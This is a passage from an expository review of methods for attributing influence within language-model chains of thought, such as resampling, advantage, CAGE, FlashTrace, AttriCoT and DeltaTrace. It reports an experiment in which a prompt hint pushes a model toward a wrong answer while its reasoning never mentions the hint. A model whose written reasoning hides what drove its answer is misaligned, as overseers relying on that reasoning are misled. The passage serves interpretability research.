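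One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially heading for 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that ended correctly jumped. The forced-answer test missed the effect of this sentence for the same reason a single-step score would. The benefit comes from the calculation the model goes on to write, and a model that has to answer immediately can't write it.

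Resampling can also produce a table of how much each sentence influences each later one. If a later check appears in 80 per cent of continuations with the original sentence and 30 per cent of those without it, the effect is 0.5. Bogdan and colleagues built a second table from fixed text by stopping the model from attending to one sentence and measuring how its predictions for each later sentence changed. They aimed to isolate direct effects, but the method does so only partly, because blocking a sentence also changes the model's internal representation of the sentences in between, even though their wording stays the same.

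The correlation between the two tables averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues take this as support for both methods, since the tables measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But the correlation is too low for one table to replace the other. They also acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model an off-distribution input, which may cause some of the disagreement.

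### Objections to the resampling scores

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026) object to the KL divergence because it doesn't show the direction of a change and it counts shifts between irrelevant answers. Suppose the answers 19, 20 and 18 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before a sentence and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after it. The divergence is 0.42 nats, although the probability of the correct answer, 19, hasn't changed. They also point out that discarding similar sentences works badly when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence. If 98 of 100 new sentences repeat the original, only two are left for the comparison.

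An alternative measure is a sentence's advantage, the change it makes to the probability that the model ends with the answer it actually gave, estimated from 50 continuations per step. In one solution, two sentences that questioned the earlier working looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. Such steps are rare. On held-out problems, only 1.8 per cent of steps by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its thinking mode, clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text alone.

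Advantage compares the estimates just before and just after a sentence, yet it captures delayed effects. The share of continuations that end in a given answer estimates an ideal forecast of that answer, which changes as soon as relevant information arrives. Regenerating the text therefore serves the same purpose as a prediction window. However, a sentence the model was certain to write has an advantage of zero, because the forecast already accounted for it. Du and colleagues accept this drawback, even though it means a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero.

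A deleted idea can also come back later in the new text, which hides its effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly to keep the idea out and count how many attempts this takes. They then measure the effect using only continuations in which the idea never returns. Those continuations could differ from the rest in other ways too, which may distort the measurement.

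### A hint that acts through the text

Macar and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the two routes of influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

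They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the reasoning up to a given sentence and let the model finish it 100 times, repeating this for every cut-off. Any remaining effect of the hint had to come through the sentences the model had already written. The hinted answer became more common as they kept more of those sentences, usually gradually rather than in a jump at any one sentence. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30 per cent less common with the hint present.

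This experiment is good evidence that a prompt can act through many small changes in the text, which a score for any single sentence would barely reflect. The size of the effect is less certain because the experiment moves text between contexts. Macar and colleagues found in other tasks that sentences moved from a different context usually had small, unstable effects.

### Crediting the prompt for a long output

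Regenerating thousands of continuations is too slow for routine use, so several recent methods estimate influence from a single fixed text. They face the problem in the marathon example, where all the credit for "42" goes to "kilometres" and none to the prompt. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a retrieval task in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. As the model's reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the credit for the final answer rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent, and the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26 to below 10 per cent.

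One solution is to trace influence back through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this with a method called CAGE. It starts with an existing attribution method's scores for how much each generated token depends on every earlier token. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest to add up to 1 for each generated token, multiplies them along each path back to the prompt, and adds the results for each prompt token. Suppose "42" depends 90 per cent on "kilometres" and 10 per cent on the question, and "kilometres" depends 80 per cent on "metric" and 20 per cent on the question. Then "metric" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the question gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

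Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, also works backward but treats a whole span of output as one target. It first attributes the final answer to earlier tokens, then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights when attributing the reasoning span to the prompt. To save time, it adds up the model's internal representations over the span instead of explaining each token separately. In their experiments, it took one step back through the reasoning. A version that traced every token individually did slightly better on a multi-step question-answering task but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

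AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), removes one sentence or other unit at a time from the fixed text and records the change in the average log probability of every later unit. The scores form a table with a row for each removed unit and a column for each later unit. Averaging the absolute scores along a row gives a windowed score that extends to the end of the text, and averaging along a diagonal gives the influence at each lag. On simple maths problems, removing the units that AttriCoT ranked highest had 3 to 19 per cent more effect than removing those ranked highest by the better version of the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors*. Like other methods that remove one unit at a time, AttriCoT can miss the influence of a result that the model states twice.

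*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log probabilities of every token in a fixed response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. It then divides the difference between the two totals into signed scores that sum exactly to that difference. To avoid the saturation problem of plain gradients, it uses the slope between each network operation's values in the two runs.

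| Method | What it scores | Does it combine a span of output? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length probing | One next-token prediction | No | One run per token of the document |
| Thought Anchors, resampling | The final answer, after regenerating the text | No | 100 continuations per sentence |
| AttriCoT | Each later unit | Only within a unit | One run per unit |
| CAGE | Any chosen output, through all paths | Yes, it adds the scores of the output tokens | One attribution per generated token or sentence |
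| FlashTrace | Any chosen output, through a few steps | Yes, it adds internal representations | Under 20 seconds for 5,000 output tokens |
| DeltaTrace | The log probability of a response | Yes, it adds log probabilities | Two forward runs and one backward pass |

### What a span includes

Summing the log probabilities of a fixed continuation can detect influence that acts through the text, provided the span includes the place where the early word made a difference. In the marathon example, changing "metric" to "imperial" leaves the log probability of "42" unchanged and lowers that of "kilometres" by ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.94 nats. The word "metric" would therefore get a score of zero if the span covered only the number, and 2.94 if it covered the whole answer. The start of the span matters here, as the length of the prediction window does for WinIT.

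The total for a whole response measures how much less likely the model would be to write exactly that text with the changed prompt, which differs from how much less likely it would be to reach the same answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a solution by algebra, and the model would get 19 either by algebra or by drawing up a table. Changing "algebra" to "a table" makes the original response extremely unlikely, so "algebra" scores highly. Path methods would also give it credit, because the answer depends on the working and the working depends on "algebra". But if the model regenerated the response with the changed prompt, the answer would hardly change.

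The usual tests can't detect this difference because they also hold the text fixed. Both Pan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues mask the highest-ranked prompt tokens and measure how quickly the log probability of the original response falls. DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks with one model, Qwen3-8B, but it uses the same masking token and the same fixed response as the test. On all ten artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, it also found more of the sentences known to contain the answer than FlashTrace did, which is better evidence for the method.

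Regeneration is harder when the model didn't write all of the text. A model working as an agent may call a search engine or run a program, and the results become part of its input. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the turns of such conversations and assigns a fixed score of 1 to the link between each tool call and its result. Measuring that link by regeneration would require running the tools again, which isn't always possible if they have already sent an email or changed a file.
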